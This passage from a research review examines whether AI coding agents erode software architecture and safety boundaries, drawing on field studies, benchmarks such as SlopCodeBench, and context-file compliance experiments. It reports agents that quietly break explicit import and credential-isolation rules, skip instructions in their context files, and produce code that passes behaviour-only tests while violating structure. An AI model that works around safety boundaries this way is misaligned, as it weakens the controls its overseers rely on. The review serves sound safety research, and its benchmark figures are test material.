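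Missing knowledge probably contributes even more to erosion when agents maintain the code. In Li and colleagues' review, ten studies cite poor or absent documentation as a cause, and two cite staff turnover. Turnover is relevant to agents because, as Ghimire and Damian point out, an agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so it is a newcomer every time. It can read everything in the repository far faster than a new employee could, but it can't learn what nobody wrote down, and much architectural knowledge is unwritten. In a study of 77 open-source projects, Monteiro found that on average only about a quarter of developers took part in any discussion of design.

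Deadline pressure, which ten studies name as a cause, is harder to judge. An agent has no personal reason to rush, and it may be able to make a thorough fix in the time a person would need for a shortcut. But the people who assign and review its work still have deadlines. If they ask for the quickest change that passes the tests, or approve a change without reading it closely, deadline pressure still affects the code. Causes such as low morale, which Eick and colleagues also list, have no obvious equivalent in an agent.

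A change in how the telephone company organised its work may be a closer parallel. At first each developer owned certain modules, and a new feature involved the owners of every module it touched. Later, developers owned features and changed code wherever they needed to. Eick and colleagues mention this as a complication for their analysis of faults, not as a proven cause of decay. A coding agent usually works in the second way, editing whatever files its task seems to require and having no lasting responsibility for any of them. Under the older arrangement, the owner of `broker` would have had to make the change that let `planner` read a token, and might have refused.

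Existing violations will probably mislead agents at least as much as they mislead people. Ghimire and Damian note that an agent gets mixed signals when a written rule and the surrounding code disagree, because it learns from both. A person can ask a colleague which to follow, but an agent can ask only if its instructions and users allow the interruption.

Agents could improve on the human record of repair. The developers in Rosik and colleagues' study left violations in place because restructuring was risky, and Li and colleagues list labour as one of the obstacles. Agents reduce the labour, but they reduce the risk only if the tests would reveal a mistake. The tests in the example service would still pass if a restructuring exposed a credential.

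## Have real codebases decayed faster since coding agents arrived?

Field studies show that projects tend to produce more code after adopting AI coding tools, and that the code becomes more complex. They don't show that module boundaries break more often. Larsen and Moghaddam's study of dependencies between modules found no clear change in the number of architectural smells. Ghimire and Damian counted broken dependency rules directly but confirmed only 14 commits that added violations, too few to tell whether agents and people differ.

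### Complexity and warnings after adoption

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a coding agent by comparing the change in projects that adopted one with the change in similar projects that didn't. Most projects grow and become more complicated over time, so if we only compared adopters before and after, we would mistake changes that were coming anyway for effects of the agent. Comparing adopters with other projects on a single date is misleading too, because busy projects may be both more complicated and quicker to try new tools. Suppose the average adopter goes from 200 warnings to 300 in a year, while similar projects without the tool go from 200 to 240. The estimated effect of the tool is the adopters' increase of 100 minus the others' increase of 40, or 60 warnings.

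The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that adopters would have changed as much as the other projects if they hadn't adopted the tool. Nobody can observe this, but researchers make it more plausible by choosing comparison projects with similar histories and checking that the two groups weren't already diverging before adoption.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and 1,380 similar repositories that did not. It dated each adoption from the first Cursor configuration file in the project's history. The groups passed the check for earlier drift. After adoption, warnings from a static-analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by nearly 42%. The number of lines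 added each month jumped three- to fivefold at first and fell back after two months, but warnings and complexity stayed high.

Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase, so they tend to rise as a program grows. He et al. therefore also modelled how size, output and quality affect each other from month to month. In that model, codebase size explained most of the increase. Cursor had no significant effect of its own on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Most of the increase probably came from writing more code, and a smaller part from writing more complicated code.

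These results describe fairly old tools. The data end in August 2025, and many of the projects adopted Cursor before its agent mode became the default in February 2025. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice at the time, not of using AI compared with using none.

Complexity scores are also a poor guide to whether code respects module boundaries. In the example service, nested conditions could raise `planner`'s score without it ever touching `broker`, while the one-line import that lets `planner` read a token would barely change the score. Researchers still debate how well such scores indicate maintainability, according to *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026).

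### Autonomous agents and committed instructions

Cursor users mostly worked alongside the tool in an editor. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied agents that submit whole pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed to a project. The study used the same method, with data up to November 2025, and dated adoption from a repository's first pull request by an agent.

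Among adopters, the 401 repositories with no sign of earlier AI editor use saw commits rise by 36% and lines added by 77%. In the 117 that had already used an AI editor, neither changed significantly. Complexity rose in both groups, by 35% in the first and 43% in the second. Warnings rose by 18% in the first group and 19% in the second, although the second increase was not statistically significant.

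In the experienced projects, complexity increased without a matching increase in output, so volume alone cannot explain it. But complexity was already higher than in the comparison group two months before the first agent pull request. Agarwal and colleagues call these early differences concerning, although they found no sustained earlier trend. The agents may have made the code more complex, or the projects may already have been growing more complex.

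Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these adopters in *A Few Pages of Markdown* to see whether written instructions made a difference. They separated repositories with AI configuration, such as context files, coding standards or agent definitions, from those without it. The table shows their estimates for projects where agents were the first AI tool.

| Change after adopting agents | No committed configuration | Some committed configuration |
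|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

The evidence doesn't establish that a context file halves the damage. Only 3.8% of the configured projects in this group had committed any configuration before they adopted an agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that teams that write such files may also review code more carefully or use better models. The difference in complexity is also uncertain. Based on the published standard errors, and assuming the two estimates are independent, it is about 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two.

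The study recorded only whether configuration existed, so it can't show whether a rule such as "only `broker` reads credentials" has any effect. Configuration can also go out of date. In a separate sample of company repositories, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams never changed 73.8% of their configuration files after first committing them. Such a file could easily describe a design that the team has since abandoned.

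### Dependencies between modules

Larsen and Moghaddam looked at the connections between modules instead of the code inside them. They compared 74 open-source Java projects that showed traces of agent use with 77 similar projects that did not. They followed each for 13 months, made up of the month of adoption and six months on either side. A tool called Arcan counted four kinds of architectural smell:

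- dependency cycles;
- hubs, which depend on many other parts and have many parts depending on them;
- oversized components;
- unstable dependencies, where a package relies on one that is less stable than itself.

Relative to the comparison group, the adopters' code grew by 12.8% and their smell count rose by 1.1%. If adoption had no effect, a difference in smell count at least this large would still appear about 82% of the time (p = 0.82). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% fewer smells to 11% more. The study found no evidence of faster decay, but it can't rule out a moderate increase.

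Smell density, the number of smells per thousand lines, fell by 6.7%, but only because the amount of code grew. A program with 300 smells in 100,000 lines has a density of 3. If it grows to 112,800 lines and keeps all 300 smells, its density falls to about 2.7. The study's decline is smaller than the one in this example, partly because the study adds one to every density before taking logarithms. Density is an especially poor measure for a safety boundary, because an import that exposes a token is just as dangerous in a large program as in a small one.

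Missing data make even the fall in density uncertain. Larsen and Moghaddam began with 180 projects and lost 29, mostly because Arcan failed on them, often by running out of memory on the largest. Slightly more adopters than comparison projects dropped out. If density rose in the missing projects, the reported fall would be too large. A worst-case calculation for this kind of loss puts the fall between 2.3% and 9.9%, and a fall of 2.3% would be indistinguishable from no change.

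The total count could also hide changes in the rarer smells, because projects averaged 333 dependency cycles and fewer than ten of any other smell. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, which would be statistically significant if it were the only smell tested but is not after correcting for testing four. The increase is worth checking in a larger sample, since a habit of importing whatever is convenient would probably produce it.

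Code smells are also only a proxy for erosion, and six months after adoption is short compared with the years over which Eick and colleagues tracked the telephone switch.

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period, comparing versions of 50 established Java and Python projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. Quality stayed largely stable, and the density of code smells was lower in the most recent versions. Code smells are small maintainability problems, such as unused variables, and are different from architectural smells. The absence of a general collapse is reassuring. But every project eventually used agents, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without them. The quality measures also include densities, which can fall without any repairs.

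### Why the findings seem to disagree

The studies mostly measured different things. He and colleagues measured how complex the code was throughout a project, while Larsen and Moghaddam measured how packages and classes depended on each other. These measures overlap only partly. Larsen and Moghaddam cite work by Esposito and colleagues in which about a third of static-analysis warnings never occurred alongside an architectural smell. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that AI tools may write more complex code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them. This would fit both sets of results, but nobody has tested it.

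The samples also differ. Nearly half of He and colleagues' repositories were mainly TypeScript, and the median repository was less than a year and a half old. Larsen and Moghaddam studied only Java projects, which were more than six years old on average. In an older project, new code may fit into an existing structure, whereas in a young one the agent helps create the structure.

He and colleagues found no extra warnings due to Cursor in a model that accounts for the size of the code. Larsen and Moghaddam appear to contradict this by comparing He and colleagues' 30% rise in warnings with a 28.6% rise in lines and inferring that each line got slightly worse. But the 28.6% refers to lines added per month, not to the total size of the code, so the comparison can't show whether warnings per line increased.

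### Rules that were broken when written

Ghimire and Damian came closer to measuring whether code breaks its project's own rules, which is the question that matters for a safety boundary. They found 184 checkable dependency rules in the context files of 115 open-source projects. Of these, 126 restricted imports between parts of the same project, and the rest restricted the use of outside libraries. A language model translated each rule into a machine-checkable form, and a person reviewed every translation. An ordinary program then checked the code's import lines against the rules.

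At least 33 of the rules, or 18%, were already broken on the day someone wrote them. For 26 of those, every offending import was older than the project's first context file. One project's file banned one JSON library from business code that already imported it in 107 places. Another banned a user-interface library that the team said it was removing. The code had 132 forbidden imports when the team wrote that rule and 74 at the end of the study.

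Rules like these describe the architecture a team wants to reach, so violations don't show that the code has decayed since the rule appeared. Someone who counted violations in 2026 and attributed them to agents would often be blaming agents for older code. To measure decay, researchers need to find out when each violation entered the code, as Ghimire and Damian did.

Existing violations also matter for safety. Suppose the example service's context file states that only `broker` reads credentials, but an old script elsewhere already reads them. An engineer who relies on the file would think the boundary had held, when it had never existed. The true share of rules with existing violations is probably above 18%, because Ghimire and Damian examined 40 rules that had seemed to hold and found that their program had missed a violation in five.

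Only four rules held at first and then broke. Before human review, the program flagged 51 rules as broken when written, and 50 of them were still broken at the end of the study. But the study followed a typical context file for just 67 days, and breaks at that rate could add up over several years.

### New violations by agents and by people

After the rules were in place, developers and agents made 7,480 commits to code that the rules covered. Ghimire and Damian classified 1,728 of these as agent-assisted because they carried a visible trace, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. They then reviewed every commit that their program flagged.

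| | Agent-assisted commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to covered code | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Commits that added a confirmed violation | 5 | 9 |
| Share | 0.29% | 0.16% |

The agent-assisted share is about 1.8 times as high, but it is based on only 14 commits, so chance could easily explain the gap. Ghimire and Damian also compared the two groups within each project, because some projects are more prone to violations than others. This gave an odds ratio of 2.6 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 10.2), where 1 would mean no difference. The data are compatible with anything from slightly fewer violations by agents to about ten times as many. They estimate that reliably detecting a 1.8-fold difference would take about 54,000 commits, roughly seven times their sample.

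Repairs followed a similar pattern. Only two of the 29 commits that removed a forbidden import were agent-assisted, when about seven would be expected if both groups made repairs equally often. This is also weak evidence against the hope that agents will clean up violations that people leave behind, and agents may have been given few such tasks.

The five agent-assisted violations were ordinary design breaches. For instance, one commit imported a graphical toolkit into a layer meant to be independent of it, and another used a library directly instead of through the project's wrapper. The rules were in files written for agents to load, so the agents had probably seen them. Agents might break unwritten rules more often. The program checked only import lines, so it could not detect other kinds of violation.

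Agents can also introduce flaws about as often as people do. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes to files that define cloud servers and their settings. It matched 2,645 pull requests by agents with human ones from the same repository and period, and checked them for poor practices known as sustainability smells. Agents introduced smells in 10.4% of their pull requests and people in 10.3% of theirs. The task and the repository mattered more than who wrote the change. These smells are not boundary violations, but with a sample this large, a big difference between agents and people is unlikely for this kind of flaw.

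Security flaws may follow a different trend from general untidiness. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ran static analysis before and after each of about 302,600 commits by AI assistants across 6,299 repositories. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Overall, the assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. Code smells made up 89% of the new issues, so a count of all issues would be a poor measure of security.

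Most of the security issues were risky coding patterns, such as unsafe handling of file paths. The code smell closest to a boundary violation was the use of "protected" members, which are parts of a program whose names mark them as internal. Liu and colleagues counted 19,796 new uses. `planner` does something similar when it calls `broker`'s internal `read_token` function. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done better. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still in the latest version of the code.

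### How faster output raises the total

The expected number of new violations is the rate per commit multiplied by the number of commits. Agents can therefore increase the total by helping a team make more commits, even if their violation rate is the same as people's.

There is good evidence that coding agents raise output. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026. Those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study. These engineers already had other AI tools, so the total effect of AI on their output could be larger.

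For a safety boundary, the chance of at least one violation matters more than the total number of violations. Over *n* commits, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or one minus the survival probability from the credential isolation example. If we use Ghimire and Damian's two rates as *p* for illustration, and assume that they stay constant and that commits are independent of each other, the chance passes 50% after about 240 agent-assisted commits or about 430 other commits. The table applies the same rates to a hypothetical team that makes 100 commits a month to code covered by a rule, and to the same team if its output rises by 24% or doubles.

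| Rate per commit | Commits per month | Expected violations per year | Months until a 50% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 100 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 0.16% | 124 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.16% | 200 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.29% | 100 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.29% | 124 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.29% | 200 | 7.0 | 1.2 |

Doubling output at the lower rate produces slightly more violations than moving to the higher rate with the same output. If both rise, the effects multiply, so at the higher rate and with 24% more commits, the team would expect about 2.2 times as many violations as it started with.

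These numbers are rough. With only five agent-assisted cases, the uncertainty in the count alone would put the 50% point anywhere from about 100 to 740 commits. The range for other commits, based on nine cases, is about 230 to 970, so the two ranges overlap heavily. The rates also come from ordinary design rules in many different projects. A credential boundary might have a lower rate because developers treat it with more care, or a higher one because a secret can escape without an import.

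Violations don't occur independently either. Monteiro found that they often came in bursts. If one careless change adds twenty violations at once, the average per year can stay the same while more months pass with none. The calculation also leaves out repairs, which would lower the number of violations present at any time.

Whatever the true rate of new violations per commit is, a team whose output rises by 24% has to cut that rate by about a fifth to keep its yearly number of new violations steady, and a team that doubles its output has to halve the rate.

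## How do coding agents treat a program's structure in experiments?

Unlike field studies, experiments can hold the project, the task and the instructions constant, which makes it easier to separate what an agent did from what was already happening in its project. In experiments, agents that repeatedly extend their own code tend to add new logic to functions that are already complicated. Agents given explicit rules about structure often follow them, but not always. None of the experiments tested a permission gate or a credential store, so applying the results to safety boundaries requires some inference.

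### Agents extending their own code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task in a codebase that people designed, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from a specification. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and the program it has written so far, but no record of its earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program must do, such as which commands it accepts and what it prints, and leave the internal structure to the agent. The agent never sees the tests or the quality scores.

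In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third matches patterns in the code's structure, the fourth makes automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. If the agent scatters Python-specific logic through the first version, it has a lot to rewrite for the second and fifth.

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested completed any problem from start to finish. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best strict solve rate on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, at 16.3% (32 of 196 checkpoints). A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make the program fail every later checkpoint. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests, which cover what the specification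 explicitly describes, at 69% of checkpoints.

### How the erosion score works

The benchmark's main measure of structure is "structural erosion", which is narrower than architecture erosion. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a CC of 1, and each extra branch or loop adds one. Every function *f* has a complexity mass:

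mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

where SLOC is its number of lines of source code. The erosion score is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10. Take an invented program with three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `format_reply` | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| `load_settings` | 8 | 25 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| `run_tool` | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

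Only `run_tool` is above the threshold, so the score is 72 / 124, or 0.58. Suppose an agent has to support another tool. If it adds the logic to `run_tool`, the function grows to 49 lines with a CC of 16, its mass rises to 112, and the score rises to 112 / 164, or 0.68. If it instead writes a separate 16-line function with a CC of 4 and leaves `run_tool` unchanged, the score falls to 72 / 140, or 0.51.

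Because of the threshold, a small change to a small program can change its score sharply. If `run_tool` had a CC of 10, it would not count and the score would be zero. One more branch would raise the score to about 0.56.

Like the complexity scores in the field studies, SlopCodeBench's score doesn't depend on which module calls which, so a program in which every module reads every credential could score zero. The benchmark's problems also have no intended architecture, so an agent has no module boundary to violate. The score captures a habit of adding code to whichever function already handles something similar. That habit could also lead an agent to put code in the wrong module, but SlopCodeBench did not test this.

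### What happened over repeated extensions

The erosion score rose in 77% of runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of redundant code, rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, partly because the programs got larger.

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line program for managing resources. The `main` function initially had 38 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 13, and used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own code for reading seven options, which repeated the same pair of branches for each one. It never moved the repeated code into a shared function.

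Erosion scores barely predicted failure at the next checkpoint. Their correlation was −0.02 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.17 with its cost. Eick and colleagues found something similar in the telephone switch, where a module's complexity did not improve their predictions of faults once they accounted for its recent changes. So an agent can keep adding features to badly structured code for some time with little sign of the problem in test results.

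For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 open-source Python repositories, which averaged 0.34, half the agents' average of 0.68. The score rose over time in 53% of the human repositories with enough data, and the typical increase from one sampled commit to the next was about a fifth of the agents' increase per checkpoint.

The difference between the agents' scores and the human projects' scores is more informative than the difference in how fast those scores changed. Each agent checkpoint adds a whole set of features to a young program, where one large function can shift the score considerably. The human samples were up to 30 commits from a project's entire history, and a single commit barely moves the score of a mature codebase. The agents were also told only to satisfy the specification, while many of the human projects presumably had reviewers who cared about structure.

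Newer models have not clearly improved on this measure. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scored 0.49, lower than either setting of GPT-6 Astra on the leaderboard. How much effort a model puts into reasoning may matter more, judging by the three newer models that appear at two settings:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Strict solve rate | Erosion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 |
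| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 |

All three had lower erosion scores with more effort, although two of them solved fewer checkpoints. The two GPT-6 Astra runs used different versions of the harness, so effort may not be the only cause of the gap between them.

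### What better prompts changed

In the basic prompt, Orlanski and colleagues told the agent to write a program that fully satisfies the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." They also tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, including very large functions and long if/else chains, and another with an instruction to plan before coding.

Both prompts lowered the erosion score, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. The reduction is up to a third in the abstract, up to 62.3% in a summary of the results, and 34% to 58% in the detailed comparison. The average scores for the prompt that listed bad habits fit the last of these:

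| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt listing bad habits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 57% |

With this prompt, two of the three models scored below the human average of 0.34. Such a large effect from a few lines of text suggests that much of the gap between agents and people came from the agents' instructions.

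But the prompts did not slow the decline, and quality still worsened by an average of about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. A program that started at 0.21 and worsened at that rate would pass the human average after about ten checkpoints, and a harness in commercial use goes through far more changes than that. The one exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish when the prompt included the list of bad habits.

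The two prompts that improved structure also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average. GPT-5.5's strict solve rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the list of bad habits, so a team that judged its agents only by passing tests would choose the basic prompt.

### Agents with structural requirements

Safety boundaries usually come with explicit rules, so experiments that state the rules are more relevant here. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service many times, keeping its outward behaviour fixed while adding structural requirements. The simplest tasks specified only the web framework (the library that handles requests). Harder ones also required a layered architecture, a particular database, and an object-relational mapper (a library that translates between a program's objects and database tables). The experiment included 80 such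 tasks across eight frameworks.

Each finished service was scored by the share of test assertions (individual checks of behaviour) it passed, but scored zero if it broke any structural requirement. Among the more capable combinations of model and harness, the average score fell by 30 percentage points between the simplest and most demanding tasks, with individual drops of 17 to 45 points. The open model Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 86% with no extra requirements, then 66%, 53% and 46% as Dente and colleagues added them.

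Most of the drop did not come from agents breaking more architecture rules when they had more of them. When Dente and colleagues removed the penalty for breaking structural requirements, the drop was still 28 points. Most of the lost points came from services that had the required structure but behaved incorrectly, or from services that would have failed anyway. In a sample of 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, only about 1% failed mainly because they broke a structural requirement, while 71% had errors in their logic.

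Most of the drop didn't come from the architecture either. By comparing tasks that differed in a single requirement, Dente and colleagues estimated drops of 9 points from the layered architecture, 19 from PostgreSQL and 14 from SQLite. The object-relational mappers made almost no difference. Only the layering requirement resembles a module boundary, so 9 points is a better estimate than 30 of the effect of a module boundary rule.

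In another 20 tasks, agents had to restore features that had been removed from existing projects with layers and a database. They had to work out the conventions from the code. Only GPT-5.2 passed every test in more than half of its attempts, and only with one of the two harnesses. These models are now about a year old. The tasks also had no version without structural constraints, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the architecture.

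For a safety boundary, it is much better for a service to fail its tests than to break the rule. But someone then has to fix the failing service. If `planner` can't post comments because it uses `broker` incorrectly, the quickest repair may be to let it read the token directly, which breaks the rule.

Slater (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation*, tested that kind of temptation. He asked three models for a book-lending service whose core logic must not import any outside library, then told them that this logic was too slow and needed a cache. The clean solution was to define an interface in the core and put the cache elsewhere. GPT-5.1 broke the import rule in none of its five attempts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in one (a harmless import of a clock module), and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, in four. Each attempt was a single model reply, not an agent's work.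 Five attempts are also too few to measure rare violations, since a model that broke the rule 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of five clean results.

### How the description of the architecture matters

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had agents build a task-management service with seven components. The architecture's main rule was that services must never call each other directly and must communicate through an event bus, a component that relays messages between them. Canedo wrote the same architecture in five formats, ranging from prose to TypeScript code that defines each service's functions, and gave each format to six models three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the 90 resulting programs from 1 to 10, and an automated checker looked for forbidden imports.

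For Sonnet 4.6, the best and worst formats differed by only 0.17 points on average. For most weaker models the differences were larger, up to 2.42 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Canedo concludes that structured formats help weaker models most. The clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which built only a third of the required web addresses from the prose description but all of them from the TypeScript version. The evidence for a general rule is weak, however. With three programs per format, one bad run can change an average a lot, and GPT-5 was slightly more sensitive to format than the weaker GPT-5-mini.

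Having a description at all mattered far more. In three further runs, Sonnet 4.6 received the required features but no description of the architecture. It built every feature, but its average score was 5.1, compared with 8.4 when it had the prose description. None of the three programs had an event bus. The automated checker still found no violations and rated them 96.8% compliant, presumably because a program without separate services has few forbidden imports between them.

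This is a small test of one model, but the result is plausible and matters for safety code. If someone asks an agent to build a service that posts comments to GitHub and doesn't mention credential isolation, the agent may well build one that works but keeps the GitHub token next to the code the model writes. Anthropic's engineers used a similar design in the first version of Managed Agents.

The coding agents sometimes broke explicit rules. The checker found forbidden imports in 3 of Sonnet 4.6's 15 programs and 7 of the 15 by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One of the three Sonnet programs with forbidden imports had tied for the highest score in the experiment and received full marks for following the constraints. An overall quality score, even from a capable model, can therefore miss a forbidden import.

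Most agents struggled at the same point in the design. When a user comments on a task, the program has to notify the person responsible for that task. The comment service doesn't have that person's name, and the rules forbid it to query the task service. In the best programs, the component that received the web request looked up the name and passed it along. Some agents working from prose built awkward workarounds, and some quietly broke the rule. `planner` has the same problem when it needs a token's expiry date, which only `broker` may read. Rules seem most likely to fail where a feature needs information from across a boundary, so designers could look for those places in advance and provide an approved way to get the information.

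### Rules in context files

Developers of working projects often describe the architecture in a context file such as AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents solve real problems from GitHub. They used 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and 300 tasks from a standard benchmark, for which a model had generated the files.

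The files did not significantly change how many tasks the agents solved. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and generated ones lowered it slightly. Generated files also increased costs by 20% or more, because agents that had them ran more tests and read more code. Overviews of the repository did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

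Agents still responded to what the context files said. When a file mentioned the Python package manager `uv`, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the rest of the repository. A rule such as "only `broker` reads credentials" fits that advice. The experiment measured success by whether tests passed, so it can't show whether such a rule would protect the boundary.

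McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, directly measured compliance with a rule too simple to misunderstand. The context file told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions and checked about 16,000 functions. The comment never appeared without the instruction, and when the instruction was present, Sonnet 4.6 complied in roughly 60% to 68% of functions in most conditions.

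Following common advice about context files made no detectable difference to compliance. Compliance was similar whether the file had 25 lines or 500, whether the rule came at the top or the bottom, and whether the project had one context file or several. Even adding a second file that forbade comments inside functions left compliance unchanged at 64%.

The task mattered much more. Compliance was 71% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45% when it refactored an existing sidebar, although both tasks involved about the same number of functions. The sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code, so something else about it could explain the difference. But if refactoring does weaken compliance, it is a concern for safety boundaries because it often moves code between modules.

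Compliance also fell as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by an average of 5.6%. At that rate, a compliance rate of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, would fall to 69%, or about 2.2 to 1, after ten more functions. However, much of the actual decline came in the first three or four functions, and one task showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the trend only after collecting the data, so it needs an independent test.

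McMillan's percentages are a poor estimate of how often agents would break a safety boundary, because they come from a test of whether agents added a comment to every function. Agents might take more care with a rule about credentials than with a comment that has no effect on the program. To follow a dependency rule, an agent also only has to avoid one import, rather than remember to add a line to each function. The results do show that an agent can have a clear rule in its context and still fail to apply it a third of the time.

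The wording of a rule can affect how often agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 5 complied with 78% of direct instructions but only 64% of conditional ones. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. In a second comparison, two of the four combinations of agent and model complied less often with prohibitions than with direct instructions. Safety boundaries are usually prohibitions, so it may help to pair "`planner` must not read credentials" with a positive instruction, such as "send every authorised request through `broker`".

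*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that non-compliance with explicit instructions in context files was concentrated in a few instructions that agents almost never followed. Agents did best on conventions about the code itself and worse on testing and ways of working. An average compliance rate of 80% could therefore mean that agents follow four rules reliably and ignore the fifth, so a team would have to test each safety rule separately.

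### Why agents might erode structure

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these results. Most of the experiments measured outcomes without isolating causes, so some explanations are better supported than others.

One explanation is that an agent concentrates on the task in front of it. Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, argues that a model optimises for the part of the program in its prompt and can't see properties that span the whole system, so small errors accumulate. The paper is a review and reports no new experiments. The growth of Opus 4.7's `main` function fits this explanation, since each addition made sense by itself. But agents can search and read the whole repository, so they could inspect the wider structure even if they don't. An experiment could test the explanation by giving agents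 the same task with and without a prompt to inspect the callers of the code they are changing.

Agents may also copy the patterns around them. Slater suggests, without testing it, that models learn shortcuts from their training data, where quick fixes that import a database directly are more common than separated layers. There is somewhat better evidence that agents copy from the project itself. In SlopCodeBench, duplicated code grew by 96% over a run, while the density of other wasteful patterns barely changed. McMillan's results also fit, because the existing functions around the agent in the sidebar task lacked the comment. If agents do learn from nearby code, then code that already breaks a context-file rule when the rule is written gives them examples of how to break it.

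Another common explanation is that agents lack memory between sessions, and the experiments provide the least evidence about this one. Orlanski and colleagues withheld the earlier conversation at every checkpoint, so they had no runs with memory to compare. McMillan's agents failed to follow a rule within a single session, when the instruction was still in their context, so memory alone would not solve the problem. Memory might still help with unwritten decisions, such as why `broker` has an odd structure.

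The best-supported explanation is that agents deliver what someone asks for, and most tasks specify only behaviour. Orlanski and colleagues changed the prompt and cut erosion scores by a third to a half or more. When Canedo added a description of the architecture to the request, the agent included the event bus it had otherwise left out. Both experiments changed the request and kept the model the same, so they are stronger evidence than a pattern that is merely consistent with the explanation.

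That explanation may also apply to training. Developers can train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes tests, and if a test checks only behaviour, the model gets the same reward whether or not `planner` reads the token. None of these experiments varied how a model was trained, so they can't show whether such rewards cause erosion. The explanation is also incomplete, since better prompts did not stop the decline over repeated changes. The evidence on whether more capable models do better is mixed. Stronger models followed structural rules more often in Slater's and Canedo's tests, but Ghimire and Damian cite research in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and more tightly connected code, even with detailed prompts.

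## Has code that constrains AI systems been weakened by its own maintenance?

No known study has systematically examined how safety code at AI companies changes over time. In one clear public case, maintenance weakened such code, though it is unclear whether a person or an AI wrote the change. In most other reported incidents, either someone had misconfigured a test environment or a model had ignored existing limits.

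### A performance fix in Claude Code

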